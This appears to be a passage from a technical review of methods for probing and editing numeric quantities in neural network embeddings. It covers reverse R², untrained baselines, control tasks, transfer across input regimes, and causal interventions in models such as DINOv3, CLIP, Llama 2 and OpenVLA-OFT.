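The probe's reading and the model's answers often disagreed. In rendered scenes where height was a misleading cue to distance, the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B identified the closer object 99.0% of the time, but the model chose it only 42.8% of the time. Zou and Marttinen strengthened the difference between the two objects along the probe's direction, without telling the model the correct order. This raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%, while changes along random directions had almost no effect. The same intervention raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy by less than four percentage points, so a readable direction doesn't always give much control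 over the answer.

### How much an untrained network already provides

Tests with conflicting cues are also a good way to compare trained and untrained networks, because tests with agreeing cues can hide the effect of training. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* describes a network with fixed filters for small spots, followed by a layer of random weights. A classifier on that layer had to choose the picture with more dots, when one had twice as many as the other. It was 99% correct when area, contour length and dot size agreed with number, but only 65% correct when all three favoured the picture with fewer dots. After the layer had learned from unlabelled pictures of dots, the scores were 97% and 96% respectively.

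*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AlexNet, the image classifier that supplied the first layers of the "put" and "take" network. A linear classifier on an untrained AlexNet chose the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% after training on photographs. Training made more difference when pictures mixed white and black dots and the task was to choose the one with the higher proportion of white. When the correct picture had fewer white dots than the other, the untrained network was correct 49.9% of the time and the trained one 60.6%.

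Scores on conflicting cues need to be read alongside scores on agreeing cues. An AlexNet trained on random noise scored 72.5% on pairs with conflicting cues, higher than the network trained on photographs, but only 52.3% on pairs with agreeing cues. Cho and colleagues found no evidence that the noise-trained network read quantities better in general.

They also suggest a way to check whether two readings are separate. They removed the directions for number from the embedding and measured how much worse a fixed probe for proportion became, then removed the directions for proportion and tested a fixed probe for number. When they edited the embeddings to widen the angle between the two sets of directions, these removals harmed the probes less, while the probes' ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A probe can therefore be accurate and still depend on directions for another quantity.

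### Why random features are enough for a good probe

The untrained networks did well partly because number affects so much of the picture. But Kutluozen and colleagues point to a more general reason, which applies to almost any smooth property. Suppose every entry of an embedding is a random function of the picture, ψ₁(x), ψ₂(x) and so on. A property that is smooth enough can be written as a weighted average over all the random functions the network could have drawn:

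q(x) = average of β(ω)ψ_ω(x) over all ω

where ω labels the functions and β(ω) is the weight of each. An actual embedding contains only *d* of these functions, but a linear probe can use the same weights on them:

q̂(x) = (1/d) × Σ β(ωᵢ)ψᵢ(x)

This estimates the full average from a sample, as an opinion poll does. Even without training, the estimate's expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where *K* is the largest value any of the functions can take and R² is a bound on the average squared weight (unrelated to the score of the same name). If K²R² is ten times the variance of the quantity, 1,000 random entries are enough for an expected forward R² of at least 0.99.

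The theorem applies only to properties that can be built from the random functions, and a jagged property may need far more entries. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a researcher could find them from a few hundred labelled pictures. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the argument matters for embeddings with several hundred entries.

### Reverse R² and its ceiling

A high forward R² doesn't show whether a network is organised around a quantity or just happens to contain it. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also compute reverse R², the share of variance explained when they regress every entry of the embedding on the quantity.

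Imagine an embedding with 100 entries of equal variance. The first equals the quantity and the other 99 are unrelated to it. A probe that reads the first entry has a forward R² of exactly 1. But the quantity explains only that one entry, so reverse R² is

1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01

No single direction in this embedding has more than 1% of the variance, so a reverse R² of 0.01, though small, is the highest that one quantity can reach. Kutluozen and colleagues account for this limit with a *ceiling*, the share of the variance along the leading principal components, taking as many components as there are quantities. Here the ceiling is also 0.01. If one of the unrelated entries had ten times the variance, reverse R² would hardly change, at 1/109, but the ceiling would rise to 10/109, so reverse R² would be only a tenth of its ceiling.

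*Spectral concentration* measures how much the leading components themselves depend on the quantities. Kutluozen and colleagues rescale these components to equal variance and average the share of each that is linear in the quantities. In the example with one large unrelated entry, the leading component is that entry, so the score is 0.

### A simulation with known quantities

To test these measures, Kutluozen and colleagues generated pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 and turned each pair into 256 random cosine waves. They compared three two-layer networks that received only the waves. One was untrained, and the other two were trained to report the original pair, one with weight decay and one without. The table gives the results for embeddings of 1,024 numbers. For the last column, they fitted the probe to pairs near the centre of the range and tested it on pairs further out.

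| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | R² outside the fitted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.89 |

Forward R² is the same for all three. The untrained network already came close to 1 with an embedding of about 100 numbers.

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because it penalises the large weights needed to read faint signals. If a quantity has a standard deviation of 0.1 along its direction, the final layer needs a weight of 10 to scale it to 1, and the squared penalty is 100. If the network makes the signal ten times as strong, the penalty is only 1. Training with weight decay therefore favours putting the quantity on the leading directions. With weight decay, two components held 99.6% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the untrained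 network.

Spectral concentration was less decisive here because the untrained network also reached 0.71 at this width, compared with close to 1 for both trained networks.

### Positions of people and animals in DINOv3

Kutluozen and colleagues then drew 10,000 scenes of four people and two animals, each in an underwater style and a Western style. They tried to read twelve position values, two for each figure, from the single embedding of 768 numbers that summarises the whole picture. The embedding came from DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta that learns without labels.

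The average forward R² was 0.88, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a linear representation. Reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. In the underwater style, the twelve positions accounted for 35% of their maximum possible share, compared with 5% in the untrained network.

An untrained baseline is fair only if its probe is tuned as carefully as the trained network's. The untrained network's forward R² was 0.33, but most of its disadvantage came from the probe. Its embeddings have much less variance than the trained network's, so the same ridge penalty constrained its probe more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained network's R² doubled to 0.66, while the trained network's rose only to 0.91.

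The next table uses this fairer procedure. Each cell gives the trained network first and the untrained one second.

| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3, medium | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
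| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 |

Positions could be read more accurately from the untrained ResNet-50, an older design with 2,048 numbers in its embedding, than from the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their overall counts because the untrained version lacks properly set normalisation statistics, but the result shows that a forward R² of 0.95 can mean very little. Within the DINOv3 family, positions can be read more accurately from the larger encoders, although they account for less of the variance in those encoders' embeddings, perhaps because larger encoders represent more of everything else. On photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11% without training.

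Reverse R² can also be high for a network that has learned nothing. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of one object in a simple room, reverse R² was 0.11 for DINOv3 and 0.67 for the untrained version, although both had a forward R² of 0.96. Size, colour and position account for most of the variation in such simple pictures, so a network that just passes on the pixels gets a high score. The raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84.

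Nearly all the variance in the embeddings of the "put" and "take" network lies along one line, and position on that line closely follows the number of squares, so the reverse R² must be high. Random features alone cannot easily explain this. But squares on a black background are simple pictures, and covered area could dominate an untrained network's embedding in a similar way. The right comparison is with the same feature extractor before its training on actions, using pictures in which covered area does not increase with the number of squares.

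### Moving a probe from one drawing style to another

The paired styles allow a test that doesn't depend on variance. A probe fitted to underwater scenes should still work on Western ones if it measures position, because the layout is the same and only the drawing style differs. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes in one style and tested them in the other, after subtracting each style's average embedding.

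R² fell to −58.8. A score this low usually means that the estimates have the wrong scale but keep their order. If every estimate lies on the right side of the average but eight times too far from it, the correlation is still 1, while R² is 1 − 7² = −48. Rescaling the estimates on half of the target scenes raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. So part of the reading transfers, though much less than the forward R² of 0.88 within one style would suggest.

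The result of this test is less clear for some encoders. Correlations across styles averaged 0.34 for CLIP and 0.31 for its untrained version, and the untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one.

Kutluozen and colleagues stress that a low score doesn't show that a quantity is absent. Reverse R² and spectral concentration are higher for quantities that cause a lot of variance along straight directions. A network may encode a quantity faithfully in a direction with little variance, or along a curve, and get a low score on both. The character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines follows such a curve. A low score does rule out that the quantity is one of the main straight axes along which the embeddings vary, but a high score doesn't establish that it is, as the untrained networks on 3D Shapes show.

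### Numbers in text embeddings

In commercial text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for search, a quantity can also be readable without being easy to find among the main directions. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models from Google, OpenAI and Voyage AI embed numbers. For numbers between 0 and 1, a linear model recovered the value with an R² of at least 0.95, even when the numbers had up to 20 decimal places. But the first principal component accounted for only 3 to 36% of the variance, depending on the model and the number of decimals.

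That share is the highest reverse R² a single quantity can reach. Even if the first component had tracked the value perfectly, reverse R² could not have exceeded 0.36. Often the first component didn't track the value, and in Google's model the R² between the two fell as low as 0.04. When Davies and colleagues included negative numbers, the first component mostly separated negative numbers from positive ones.

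They describe the remaining variation as noise. Some of it is probably structured, since language models also encode individual digits and repeating patterns. The twentieth decimal place hardly changes a number's value, but it does change the text, so a model trained on text may encode it. The low shares therefore show that value isn't the main thing these embeddings represent, but not that they represent it badly. The clearest evidence of a poor reading is that the linear R² of Google's model dropped as low as 0.48 for very large positive and negative integers.

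### Control tasks

A *control task* tests how much of a score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), for probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model. They gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, so a probe that does well on both has low selectivity.

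Critics have questioned what the difference measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The probe may have had real information to use, because language models do represent the identity of each input word.

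A control task with randomly assigned labels can't replace an untrained baseline. Random features make smooth properties easy to read, and randomly assigned labels aren't smooth. An untrained network could therefore score well on the real counts and badly on random ones, giving high selectivity without having learned anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion for quantities.

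A variation on the control task can also test for a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves everything position can predict. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

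The same control works for counting. The researcher groups pictures by how much area the objects cover, shuffles the counts within each group and fits the probe again. If the new probe predicts the shuffled counts about as well as the original probe predicts the real ones, covered area is enough to explain the reading.

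## Test the axis on unfamiliar kinds of input

An axis can pass every check so far and still fail on inputs unlike those in the fitting data. It needs separate tests for inputs that contain more of the quantity, inputs that combine familiar properties in a new way, and inputs that show the quantity in a different form.

| Test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Fit to 1 to 10 dots, test on 11 to 30 | The scale continues beyond the fitted amounts |
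| Combination | Fit to small dots in any number and large dots up to five, test on ten large dots | The reading doesn't depend on which sizes went with which numbers |
| Regime | Fit to dots, test on raised fingers | The axis tracks something both regimes share, possibly number |

An input can be new to the probe without being new to the network. The "put" and "take" network trained on pictures of at most three squares, so its ordering of pictures with up to 30 is evidence of how the network itself handles unfamiliar input. Ding tested probes on camera positions outside the range they were fitted on, but the network may have already seen such positions in training.

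### Amounts outside the fitted range

When a range test fails, the estimates often fall back towards the average of the training data. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 networks to report properties such as an object's size and position. In their extrapolation test, they left the highest values out of training. They then measured

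r = |estimate − training average| / |true value − training average|

If the training sizes average 3 and the network gives 5 for an object of size 7, r is 2/4 = 0.5. Most values of r were between 0 and 1. On three of the four datasets, the estimates correlated negatively with the true values, which suggests that the networks also failed to preserve the order of the values. The networks still did fairly well on properties that stayed within their usual range, such as the position of an oversized heart.

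A linear probe can make the same mistake with tuned units, which respond only near one preferred number. Suppose we fit a ridge regression to the amounts 0 to 10. The units that respond to 15 are inactive in every training example, so the regression gives them no weight, as with a count left out of training. Its reading for 15 is therefore 5, the average of the training amounts.

A network's training can determine whether a probe still works on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained image encoders for robot control to predict how a scene would change. One design made the prediction directly from the embeddings of the image patches, while the other used extra embeddings that received information from the patches only indirectly. They fitted probes to clips with the target object near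 its usual position and tested them on clips with the object further from that position. A probe could still read the robot's upcoming action with an R² of 0.612 in the direct design, but could not do so reliably in the indirect one.

A range test should score order and amount separately, because a compressed scale can pass on order and fail on amount.

### New combinations of familiar properties

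Suppose the fitting data include two small dots, three small dots and two large dots, but never three large ones. If number and size each add their own vector to the embedding, then

z(three large) = z(three small) + z(two large) − z(two small)

A linear probe that reads the three familiar pictures correctly must then give 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 for the new one.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a result in the other direction for properties with two values. It requires classifiers trained on different permitted selections of examples to classify every combination of values correctly and to give the same probabilities. Under standard training, this is possible only if the embeddings are sums of this kind and the directions for different properties are at right angles.

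Real encoders' embeddings are only partly additive. Uselis and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each value of each property and tested how well sums of these averages reproduced the embeddings of whole pictures. R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They also trained linear classifiers on 10% of all combinations of values and tested them on others. On all three datasets, the classifiers tended to be more accurate for encoders with more additive embeddings. However, the classifiers only had to distinguish the values, not put them in order.

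### From two to three in four regimes

Transferring the age and crowd axes between datasets was a fairly easy test, because the pictures still showed faces or crowds. *Do vision models know that three is three?*, by Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, reports a much harder test of 46 vision encoders on the change from two to three. The pictures came from four regimes: scattered dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Each regime had 100 pictures of each number. The paper also covers nine other changes, including young to old in faces and hands, dog to horse in photographs and sketches, and clean to dirty in carpets and kitchens.

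Ideally, they would compare pictures that differ only in number, but a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in slant, thickness and style. So within each regime, they matched every picture of two with a different picture of three, using the pairing that minimized the total distance between embeddings. This assumes that pictures with similar embeddings are also alike in other respects.

Suppose a thin 2 and a thick 2 have the embeddings (0, 0) and (0, 4), and a thin 3 and a thick 3 have (3, 0) and (3, 4). Pairing thin with thin and thick with thick gives a total distance of 6, while pairing each thin digit with a thick one gives 10, so the method uses the first pairing. Both of its differences are (3, 0), with a cosine of 1 between them. The other pairing gives the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), with a cosine of −0.28.

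*Direction consistency* measures this agreement for all *n* pairs in a regime:

DC = (1/n) × Σ cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ)

Here Δₖ is the difference for pair *k*, and v₋ₖ is the average of all the other differences. Leaving out pair *k* avoids comparing Δₖ with an average that contains it. To compare two regimes, Sonthalia and colleagues took the average difference from one and calculated its mean cosine with the individual differences in the other. For a baseline, they replaced the matched pairs with random pairs from the pooled pictures. With *m* regimes, a score had to exceed the baseline at a significance level of 0.05/m², which corrects for the number of comparisons.

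A consistent direction appeared in 99.1% of the 2,530 tests within a regime, but in only 52.2% of the 13,984 tests across regimes. In this pattern, called *fragmented linearity*, a network has a direction for the same change in each regime, but the direction differs between regimes. About nine in ten of the cross-regime tests concerned everyday attributes such as clean and dirty. For the change from two to three alone, the figures were 100% within regimes and 46.9% across them.

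For five of the encoders, the next table shows direction consistency for the change from two to three. A dash means no score beat the baseline. The third column gives the score from dots to spheres, then from spheres to dots.

| Encoder | Within a regime | Between dots and spheres | Between digits and the other regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.05, – | 0.03 in one of six tests |
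| DINOv3 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.12, 0.11 | – |
| MAE | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.30, 0.34 | – |
| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.39 |

The supervised transformer, trained to name the object in a photograph, failed 8 of its 12 cross-regime tests. CLIP passed all 12.

Consistency within a regime is weak evidence that a network represents number. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 have different shapes, so a network that represents only shape could have a consistent direction between them. Agreement between dots and spheres could also come from the area they cover. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, shares a direction only between these two regimes, as it would if it tracked area. Only CLIP and SigLIP clearly show agreement between digits and objects, which covered area is less likely to explain. Both learn from captions,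 where the word "three" can accompany any of these pictures.

An axis can pass this test even when the directions from the two regimes agree only modestly. A cross-regime score is roughly the second regime's consistency multiplied by the cosine between the two regimes' average directions. In CLIP, the score from dots to digits is 0.17 and the consistency within digits is 0.66, so the cosine is about 0.26 and the two directions are about 75° apart. For dots and spheres in SigLIP, the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.70, or about 45°.

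Encoders with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions across them. For the change from two to three, Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was 0.68, which means that the two scores put about 84% of pairs of encoders in the same order. Over the ten concepts, τ ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. This is partly because less scattered differences raise both scores even if the angle between regimes stays the same. But the angle also varies between encoders. For dots and spheres, its estimated cosine is 0.11 in the supervised transformer, 0.40 in CLIP and 0.70 in SigLIP.

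Sonthalia and colleagues also used the direction from one regime to sort another regime's pictures into twos and threes. Accuracy was higher in encoders with more cross-regime consistency (τ = 0.77). To sort the pictures, they first had to estimate the midpoint between two and three in the new regime, using five pictures of each. The transfer between underwater and Western drawing styles needed a similar correction.

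### One shared step doesn't make a shared number line

The study tested only the step from 2 to 3. Other steps could point in different directions, even within one regime. On the half circle described earlier, the step from 2 to 3 is at right angles to the step from 7 to 8.

Even if all the steps point the same way, the regimes can have different zeros and units. Suppose *n* dots have the coordinate *n* and *n* fingers have the coordinate 2*n* + 5. The direction is the same, but a coordinate of 9 could mean nine dots or two fingers. To establish a shared number line, a researcher would need to test several steps and then show that one calibration works for every regime.

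Units differ between regimes in at least one language model. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, gave Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems as text or as pictures of the text. For each format and operation, they found 22 directions that control the answer. Replacing an embedding's coordinates along these directions with those from another problem usually made the model give the other problem's answer. Using one format's directions on the other recovered 53.2% of this effect. A fitted rotation raised this to 71.8% on new problems, and rescaling raised it to 91.4%. The same change in number moved the embedding about 0.65 times as far for pictures as for text.

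A failed regime test therefore shows that the axis doesn't transfer, but the two regimes may still arrange the quantity the same way along different directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found a similar pattern when language models used the numbers 1 to 9 for different tasks, such as counting and arithmetic. In one of the models, most overlaps between the directions used for different tasks were below 20%. But when Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled the arrangements to fit each other, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled the numbers.

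A researcher can use such a rotation to read the quantity in the new regime, but fitting the rotation requires matched examples from both regimes. Juan and colleagues also compared two forms of written arithmetic, which have much more in common than digits and raised fingers do.

### Written numbers across notations

A probe's score on written numbers depends heavily on which inputs count as new. Yuchi and colleagues reached an R² above 0.998 with a probe trained on both decimals and scientific notation, and they tested it on numbers placed in the same sentence used for training, a question asking which of two numbers is larger. The real test on an unfamiliar kind of input used probes trained on only one notation, which did much worse on the other.

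In scientific papers, R² was 0.51. This probe was trained on 4,000 numbers from such papers, so the low score isn't a failure to transfer. The median error was only 19%, so a minority of much larger errors probably explains most of the shortfall in R².

The seven open models made no mistakes when comparing numbers in the same notation, but they did much worse than linear classifiers when the notations were mixed.

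Some of the models were copying the prompt's only worked example, in which the second number was larger. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, and when Yuchi and colleagues reversed the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first. Giving the models up to five examples helped all of them, but the small ones still guessed when the numbers were close.

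The comparison also favours the classifiers, which were trained on 8,000 labelled questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same questions, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, close to the classifiers' average of 96%. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised the models' accuracy to 95%. Much of the original gap may come from the models' limited training on this kind of question, so a model's wrong answer is weak evidence that its embedding lacks the quantity.

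### Reporting where a reading is valid

Chemical regulators have a similar problem with regressions that predict a substance's toxicity from its structure. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) calls for a defined property, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. It also requires a separate check of each prediction, because "even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions".

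A report on an embedding axis can follow the same plan. For the "put" and "take" network, it might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of squares in a picture |
| Place in the network | Output of the feature extractor |
| Tested inputs | Scattered squares, 10 to 30 pixels wide, with contrasts from 9.8% to 100% |
| Range | 0 to 3 in training, 0 to 30 in testing |
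| Calibration | Zero from the empty picture, unit from the step to one square |
| Typical error | Within 10 to 15%, usually too low |
| Untested | More than 30 squares, other shapes, photographs, fingers, digits |

For a language model, the entry on inputs should include the wording of the prompt and the point in the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. The layer also matters, though sometimes less than expected. Štefánik and colleagues found that number probes fitted to one layer of a small Llama model worked well on most other layers, except the first and last.

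The researcher then has to check whether each new input belongs to the stated domain. Its coordinate should lie within the tested range, but that isn't enough, because a picture of raised fingers can have an ordinary coordinate on an axis fitted to dots. A second check is the distance from the axis:

r = √(‖z − z̄‖² − (v·(z − z̄))²)

where z̄ is the average embedding of the calibration inputs. If *r* is larger than for 99% of those inputs, the report should mark the reading as outside the domain. An unusual combination of familiar properties can still pass this check, so the researcher should also compare the input's known properties, such as object size and contrast, with those in the calibration set.

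## Test whether the network uses the quantity

An axis can give accurate readings throughout its stated domain and still have no effect on what the network does. Suppose two entries of an embedding both equal the number of objects in a picture, but the next layer uses only the first. A probe that reads the second entry always gives the correct count, but changing that entry does not change the network's output.

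If the next layer computes y = u·z, moving the embedding a distance α along an axis *v* changes the result by

u·(z + αv) − u·z = α(u·v)

In the example, *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), so the effect is zero. The probe's accuracy and the effect don't determine each other, because the accuracy depends on how *v*·*z* varies with the quantity and the effect depends on the angle between *u* and *v*.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a transformer to count black shapes and found that a probe's accuracy on an embedding did not reliably indicate whether that embedding affected the network's answer. The network has one embedding for each patch of the picture and another that summarises the whole picture, from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang copied embeddings from one picture into the same place in another and recorded the answer. In the last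 layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying such patches no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes on these patches were much less accurate, but copying the patches did affect the answer. For example, when they copied a square's embedding from a picture of two objects onto the same square in a picture of one object, the network answered "two".

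### Move the embedding in graded steps

If the network uses the quantity, a larger edit should change the output more, and an edit in the opposite direction should change it the other way. Finding only that an edit changes the output isn't enough.

1. Take inputs that weren't used to fit the axis and record the network's output for each. If the network answers with a digit, use the expected value, Σ d × P(d), where P(d) is the probability of digit *d*. This can shift before the most likely digit changes.
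2. Replace the embedding *z* by z + αv for several positive and negative values of α, and run the later layers as usual. The input, the weights and the part of the embedding at right angles to *v* stay the same.
3. Repeat this with random directions, moving the embedding by the same distances. Any large disturbance can change an output, so the effect along the axis has to be clearly larger.
4. Plot the change in the output against α.

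A calibrated axis predicts how much each step along it should change the network's answer. If one object corresponds to 1.5 units, steps of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 should raise the answer by one, two and three. If the answer rises by other amounts, the plot shows that the coordinate affects the answer in the right direction, but not that the later layers use the researcher's scale.

For the "put" and "take" network, we could start with two different pictures that each show two objects, which the classifier should label "shake", and move the second embedding one unit along the line. The label should change to "put", or to "take" if we move the embedding the other way. This would probably work, because the classifier has little information to use besides position along the line.

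One way to choose α is to copy the coordinate from another input:

α = v·z_source − v·z_base

This keeps the coordinate within its usual range and gives a target for the answer, which should move towards the source's amount. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets a similar standard for robot-control models, comparing the effect of an edit with that of a real change to the input.

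Moving an embedding along *v* can change other properties too, even when the rest of the embedding is held fixed. If the axis for another quantity lies at 60° to *v*, the coordinate along that axis moves half as far as the coordinate along *v*. Axes for other quantities are therefore useful controls, alongside random directions.

### Birth years and populations in Llama 2

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave an early demonstration with facts that a language model has memorised, in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Attributes in Language Models*. The paper's longer version, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, contains most of the details. For each of six properties, Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" They then used partial least squares to predict the model's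 answers from its embeddings of the names.

Seven of a possible 5,120 components predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. R² was between 0.79 and 0.84 for death year, latitude, longitude and population, but only 0.43 for elevation. Regressions on shuffled labels or random embeddings failed.

For the intervention, they moved the embeddings of 100 new names per property along one component at a time, in 80 steps covering the range of coordinates in the fitting data. The table shows some of the answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, using the fifth birth-year component, and for the German town of Zittau, using the first population component. Their largest edits were 1 and −1.

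| Edit | Popper's birth year | Zittau's population |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The rank correlation between edit and answer is 0.98 in both columns, so both responses are almost perfectly monotonic, but neither is calibrated. A small negative edit leaves the answer for Zittau's population at 40,000. In the positive direction, the first step of 0.1 multiplies the answer by 250 and the second by 130, the next two leave it unchanged, and the fifth raises it to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui point out that 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, the populations of China and the Earth in earlier years, are probably common in the training text. The coordinate may have moved evenly while the answer jumped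 from one familiar number to the next. Plotting the probabilities of several possible answers could show whether they change between the jumps.

For Popper, the model's answer changed more smoothly along the fifth component than along the first, which predicts birth year best. Pushing far enough in the negative direction along the first made the model answer 1619, and pushing further brought the answer back to 1815. The properties that were easiest to read weren't always the easiest to change. Elevation had the lowest R² but an average rank correlation of 0.88 between edit and answer, compared with 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

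The edits also affected other properties. Moving a name along the birth-year axis changed the person's stated death year, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is expected, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, edits had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the intended property and 0.53 with the others, which suggests that they partly changed a general representation of how large a number is.

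### The best-fitting probe can have no effect

How a researcher fits an axis can determine whether editing along it works. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied birth years from 1900 to 1999 in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 names. They replaced one person's coordinate with another's and measured how far the model's expected decade of birth then was from the second person's decade. They compared regressions with and without a penalty, and a direction trained directly to make the swap succeed.

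| Direction | Forward R² on the fitting data | Typical error after the swap | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.93 | 3.7 decades | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.75 | 2.7 decades | 26° |
| Trained on the swap | 0.31 | 2.5 decades | 0° |

The error was also 3.7 decades without any swap, so the best-fitting probe had no effect. Even the trained direction left most of the error.

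Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that a regression gives to each principal component:

weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the component's covariance with the quantity, σ² is its variance, λ is the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Suppose the quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 8,000 examples. Without a penalty, a useful component with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.25. A useless component with a standard deviation of 0.01 will have a small accidental covariance, typically 0.01/√8,000, or about 0.00011. Dividing that by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, more than four times that of the useful component. With λ = 10,000, the value they used for birth years, the useful component's weight becomes 0.19 and the useless component's becomes 0.00009.

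Testing on new names would have exposed the problem here, because the unpenalised probe's R² fell to about 0.62 while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.72. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe was ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, and edits along its direction still had no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of the intervention instead of the accuracy of the reading.

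A single direction can also combine parts the network uses with parts it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the embeddings of Gemma-2-9B into many signals and studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. Removing signals important for both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for signals important only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

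### The current distance and the resulting distance in a robot

In a robot, the network's output changes the quantity, so reading its current value and changing its next value can require different directions. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, using OpenVLA-OFT, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. Its last embeddings pass through a small network, the action head, which outputs the next eight movements. The simulated task was to put a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates.

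They first tested what a probe could predict. From 404 moments in the task, they ran 32 different movement sequences each and recorded where the mugs ended up. The embedding gave the white mug's current height with an R² of 0.96, but using the current height as a forecast of the height after the movements gave only 0.64. They then added a term that depends on both the embedding *z* and the movements:

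change = z·(L S)

*S* is a list of numbers that summarises the movement sequence, such as the total movement in each direction, and *L* is a fitted matrix. Multiplying the two lets the same movement have different effects in different situations. With this term, R² rose to 0.95.

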